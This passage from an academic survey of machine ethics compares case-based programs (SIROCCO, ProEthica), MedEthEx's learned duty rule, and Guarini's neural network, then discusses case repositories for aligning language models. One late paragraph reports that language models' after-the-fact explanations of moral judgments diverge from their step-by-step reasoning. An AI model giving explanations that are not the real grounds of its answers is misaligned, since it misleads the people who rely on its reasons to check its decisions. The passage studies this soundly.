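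Rauch and Weber build explicitly on McLaren's idea of defining principles through the cases in which the Board applied them. Like him, they attend to the order of events and use the Board's citations as a test. They describe SIROCCO as tied to one domain and present their own framework as extendable to medicine and law, but so far their implementation covers only engineering.

Unlike SIROCCO, ProEthica retrieves cases by converting each component into a separate embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer compare texts by meaning. A user can therefore see that two cases share principles but involve different actions, which a single similarity score would hide. Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested this approach on 119 of the Board's cases. Their structured methods recovered the Board's cited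 precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection and did better than embeddings of whole sections of text.

Random selection is an easy baseline to beat. Ten cases drawn at random from the other 118 would include about 8% of the cited precedents on average. If the test had counted the top ten results, 3 to 8 times that rate would mean finding between a quarter and two-thirds of them. That would be useful to a committee with a large archive, but the committee would still need to search for the rest.

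A committee with a new complaint has only the facts, whereas a published opinion also contains the Board's analysis. If the 119 representations drew on that analysis, retrieval would probably be less accurate for a new complaint.

*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) reports a second study, in which evaluators with engineering training judged each of ProEthica's five analytical views helpful for analysing cases. Rauch's 2025 design was meant to support professionals' judgment without replacing it. The 2026 version has the more ambitious aim of helping ethics committees determine whether a professional's actions were ethical, a question SIROCCO leaves entirely to its user.

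## What McLaren thinks machines can do in ethics, and the alternatives

McLaren argued that machines should help people reason about ethics and leave the decision to them. He made the argument in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, published as an article in 2006 and again as a book chapter in 2011. By then, other researchers had built programs that give a verdict on a moral case, including two that also learn from examples.

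### Support or replacement

McLaren opened the article by asking how machines can support people in ethical reasoning or, "even more significantly", replace them. He thought this was as difficult as any task in AI. Besides open-textured principles and the lack of an agreed theory, he cited the premises people rely on in ethical decisions. These vary widely, nobody fully understands them, and they are often connected to religious belief.

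These difficulties don't show that a machine should never make moral decisions, since people make them every day without an agreed theory or a full understanding of their own premises. But the difficulties matter more for a machine that replaces a person than for one that supports a person. A program that has to act must settle on one answer, whereas Truth-Teller can print the arguments for Victor and for Terry without choosing between them.

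McLaren also argued that reaching an ethical conclusion is the obligation of a human decision maker, and would be even if his programs could reach correct conclusions by themselves. He thought a program that proposed decisions would oversimplify that obligation and assume that one form of ethical reasoning is best. He wanted his programs to give people relevant information and stimulate their moral imagination.

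This is convincing for the engineers SIROCCO was meant to help. An engineer who conceals a structural defect is answerable for it, whatever a program suggested. It is less helpful for a machine that has to act when nobody is there to consult. A World Economic Forum article (2016) gives the example of a search and rescue robot, which has to set priorities according to how many victims an area may contain and how likely they are to survive. Under the article's proposal, machines would act alone only where ethicists agree on what behaviour is acceptable. McLaren could reply that people still make the moral decision when they set the robot's priorities, but they would need a method for turning their judgments into instructions, and his programs do not provide one.

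McLaren planned to use one of the two programs as the basis for an intelligent tutor in ethics, meaning software that responds to each student's work as a human tutor would. Teaching would probably have suited the programs better than professional use. Encoding a case by hand is a chore for a working engineer, but it gives students practice in ethical analysis because they have to decide which facts belong in the chronology. A poor match also does less damage in a classroom, where students can learn from explaining why a precedent doesn't fit.

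His early work on ethics still attracts occasional attention. According to the University of Pittsburgh, a September 2016 CNN article called "Robots: Lifesavers or Terminators?" quoted him about his doctoral research.

### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program that would recommend what to do. They describe one, MedEthEx, in *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007), an article that shares its title with their later collection. MedEthEx is based on W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties. Ross gave no procedure for settling conflicts between these duties, so MedEthEx learns one from cases that ethicists have already decided.

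It deals with a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health care worker recommends, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Someone scores each option on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. In one example, a man has an infection that is likely to kill him. He refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication.

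| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Benefit the patient | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect the patient's autonomy | −1 | +2 | −3 |

The differences add up to +5 in favour of trying again. The Andersons thought the worker should accept the refusal, because the decision was fully the patient's own. If they were right, equal weights give the wrong answer, and the program has to find a better rule.

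It does so by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule consistent with a set of examples. Each training case supplies a positive example, in which the right option beats the other, and a negative example with the two reversed. The program adds conditions to a very general rule until it no longer covers any negative examples, and adds alternative conditions until it covers all the positive ones. Writing Δ for the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, the rule it found amounts to this:

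Try again if Δ(autonomy) ≥ −2, and either Δ(harm) ≥ 1 or Δ(benefit) ≥ 3.

Under the rule, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would even slightly violate the duty to avoid harm, or seriously violate the duty to benefit the patient. The religious patient's autonomy difference is −3, so the worker should accept his decision. If he had refused because of a false rumour that the drug was unsafe, accepting would score only +1 for autonomy. The difference would then be −2, so the worker should try again.

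The possible harm and the benefit at stake can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The Andersons trained MedEthEx on four of them, and the resulting rule gave what they considered the right answer in the other fourteen. The rule is more valuable than the labour saved, which is trivial because an ethicist could have answered all eighteen cases in an afternoon. The Andersons believed nobody had stated the rule before, and anyone can now read it and look for a counterexample.

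SIROCCO doesn't offer that, because it defines principles only extensionally. MedEthEx uses cases to produce an intensional definition, a statement of conditions, and could then discard the cases. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' article for general readers, makes the wider claim that logic can abstract ethical principles from particular cases. McLaren had doubted that anyone could define principles precisely enough for deduction. MedEthEx shows that this is possible for a small problem once someone has turned the facts into scores.

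The problem of open texture reappears in the scoring. Suppose a nurse suspects that the religious patient is giving in to pressure from his family. MedEthEx will recommend trying again if she scores the autonomy of his refusal as +1, and accepting his refusal if she scores it as +2. She therefore has to answer the hardest question in the case, whether the refusal is fully autonomous, before the program can help. The list of duties is also fixed. If the patient has three small children, the nurse can't enter their interests without a new duty and new training cases.

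The Andersons make two further assumptions that McLaren avoided. They assume that designers can settle on an approach to ethics, which *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes as the first step in making ethical decisions computable. They also assume that ethicists will agree about the training cases. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, they predict such a consensus in many of the areas where autonomous systems are likely to work. That may well be true of reminding patients to take their pills, but it is harder to believe of the disputes that reach an ethics board.

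### Guarini's network

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tested an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy in an article in the same 2006 special issue as McLaren's. Dancy is a leading defender of particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. He had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn to judge cases without such principles.

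Guarini trained a small network on short descriptions of killing and letting die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Each might give who killed whom, the motive and the consequences. Training adjusted the numerical strength of the network's connections until its outputs matched the labels. It could then classify some cases it had not seen, although it contained no statement that killing in self-defence differs from killing for money.

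Like MedEthEx, the network gives a verdict, but nobody has to choose a list of duties or score them. Someone still has to choose which facts go into the descriptions and label the training cases correctly. The labels may also follow a principle that the labeler never stated, so a network that works without explicit principles doesn't show that morality has no principles.

Its main weakness, compared with Truth-Teller, is that it gives no reasons. It outputs only the word "unacceptable", so Victor's client or an ethics board has no reasoning to examine. Guarini also saw a limit to Dancy's suggestion. He concluded that people may be able to classify some cases without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how they reclassify a case when they notice that two of their judgments conflict and revise one of them.

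### Whether similarity depends on principles

Critics of case-based ethics can object that it relies on unstated principles. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, only some of which matter. The librarian who compares glucose tablets with an inhaler has to know that medical need is relevant and that the colour of the packet is not. If that knowledge comes from a principle, the librarian is only applying the principle when comparing the two cases.

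The objection succeeds against anyone who wants to reason from cases alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* mentions "anti-theorists", who recognise only particular truths about morality. They would have to explain how they pick out the relevant similarities. McLaren did not hold that view. Truth-Teller has Sissela Bok's four general reasons built in, and SIROCCO retrieves provisions of a code along with cases.

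His best reply is that knowing what can matter is much less than knowing what to do. The librarian may know that medical need and mess are both relevant but have no rule for a diabetic reader with a leaking carton of juice. Past rulings can help her because they show how people weighed the two when both were present. Truth-Teller illustrates this poorly, since it compares reasons by a fixed rule. SIROCCO is a better example because the Board's opinions record which provision prevailed and on what facts.

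### Whether precedents can justify anything

A program that follows precedents inherits mistakes such as the engineers' old ban on price competition, but relying on precedents also raises a more basic problem. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson warn AI designers against the naturalistic fallacy, the attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Even if the Board has ruled a certain way forty times, it doesn't follow that engineers ought to behave accordingly.

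A defender of precedents can answer that the Board's opinions, unlike a survey of what engineers do, are moral judgments with reasons attached. A reader can reject a judgment if its reasons are bad. Courts overrule their own precedents on that basis, and casuists can revise a settled case when it conflicts with others they are more sure of. SIROCCO could not reject or revise a precedent by itself, but it shows users which opinion a suggestion came from. An engineer can then read the opinion and disagree with it, an opportunity that Guarini's network does not give its users.

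The same objection applies to MedEthEx, whose principle is only as good as the ethicists' verdicts in four cases. Two of the three critics, Hooker and Kim, had already made a similar complaint in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018). They fault the Andersons' system for relying on moral intuitions, which can conflict. They would rather derive principles from the formal properties that a person's reasons must have to be coherent, and express them in quantified modal logic, a formal language for statements about what is possible or necessary.

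One of their tests is, roughly, whether a person could still achieve her purpose if everyone with the same reasons acted as she does. Dr. Lewis, who considered exaggerating his patient's condition so that Medicare would pay for a longer stay, probably fails it. If every doctor with a tired patient sent in a false report, Medicare would stop believing the reports. We can reach that result without a precedent, but it depends on how we describe his reasons. Very few doctors have a patient who will die if the hospital sends her home, and Medicare might go on trusting reports even if all of those doctors lied. Casuists consider choosing the right description the hardest part of the problem, and comparing Dr. Lewis's patient with clearer cases is a reasonable way to choose one.

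### Whether retrieval leaves out the moral part

SIROCCO might give an engineer three provisions and five past cases, and she would still not know what to do. On this view, SIROCCO is good at finding relevant material, but the ethical reasoning starts only after it has done so.

McLaren would accept this description of the program, since he designed it that way. He could add that finding the considerations is a large part of moral thinking. Many people who act badly at work never notice that a duty applies to them, and Engineer A might have acted differently if someone had shown him an earlier case in which an engineer kept quiet about a danger. This is a good defence of SIROCCO as an aid, but it doesn't show that retrieval models ethical reasoning as a whole, because the user still has to do Strong's last step, judging which paradigm is closest.

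The programs that do give verdicts also leave out the problem of deception. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs points out that researchers had concentrated on choosing the right action in a well-formed moral problem, and uses a simple task to show that this isn't enough, because people may deceive a machine into acting wrongly. A relative who wanted the religious patient treated against his will could tell MedEthEx's user that the patient was confused. This would change the scores and the recommendation, and the program would have no way to detect the lie. McLaren's programs are equally easy to deceive, but they leave a person in charge who may notice.

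### The work's place in machine ethics

Most computer models of moral decisions use rules based on formal logic. Case-based programs are among a smaller group of alternatives that includes neural networks and, more recently, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. McLaren's preference for supporting people was common among the pioneers. *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* describes the first systems capable of explicit moral reasoning as mainly tools for decision support.

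The field has since moved towards machines that act. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey published in 2025, cites McLaren's 2006 article but defines the subject as building ethical considerations into the decisions machines make. It sorts the research by the source of the ethical considerations, the way the machine decides and the method of evaluation. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO fit easily under the first and third headings but badly under the second, because neither program makes decisions.

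Researchers have also revived cases as a way to align language models, that is, to make them behave as people want. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model revises its answers according to written principles. Feng, Chen, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed adding a store of judged cases, partly because people hold different and conflicting values. They would collect questions that people might ask an AI system in some field and hold workshops with experts to identify how such questions vary. A language model would then generate variations, and members of the public would judge them. In legal advice, for example, a question might come from a tenant who wants to stop paying rent, and the variations might change how soon the tenant faces eviction or whether a lawyer is available. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a related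 method in which people and a language model consult past judgments before making new ones, and reported that both made better decisions on two tasks.

Both proposals draw the idea from law, and *Case Repositories* also draws on the teaching of ethics and on case-based reasoning in general. Its dimensions serve much the same purpose as HYPO's. In SIROCCO, the Board's opinions help an engineer think, whereas in both proposals the precedents would shape what the model itself tells the tenant, possibly with nobody checking. This makes the objection about inherited errors and the choice of people who judge the cases more important.

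Unlike Guarini's network, language models can give reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answers. On several hundred variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save others, models' step-by-step reasoning tended to favour duties, while their later explanations leaned more towards consequences. Truth-Teller's reasons are cruder, but they come directly from the comparisons it made.

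Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise the usual tests of models' moral competence for focusing on whether a model's judgments match people's. A model can give the popular answer for a bad reason, or because the story made the important facts obvious. The same three and two colleagues had examined the second possibility in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), where they compared six leading models with professional philosophers and people without training in ethics. On standard short dilemmas, the models generally did better than untrained people. When the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than untrained people.

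Newer models may do better, but the result identifies a step that McLaren's programs never had to perform, which is picking out the relevant facts. A person always did this before Truth-Teller or SIROCCO began. A language model with a repository of precedents would have to do it unaided, and if it missed the fact that made a precedent relevant, it would probably retrieve the wrong precedent.
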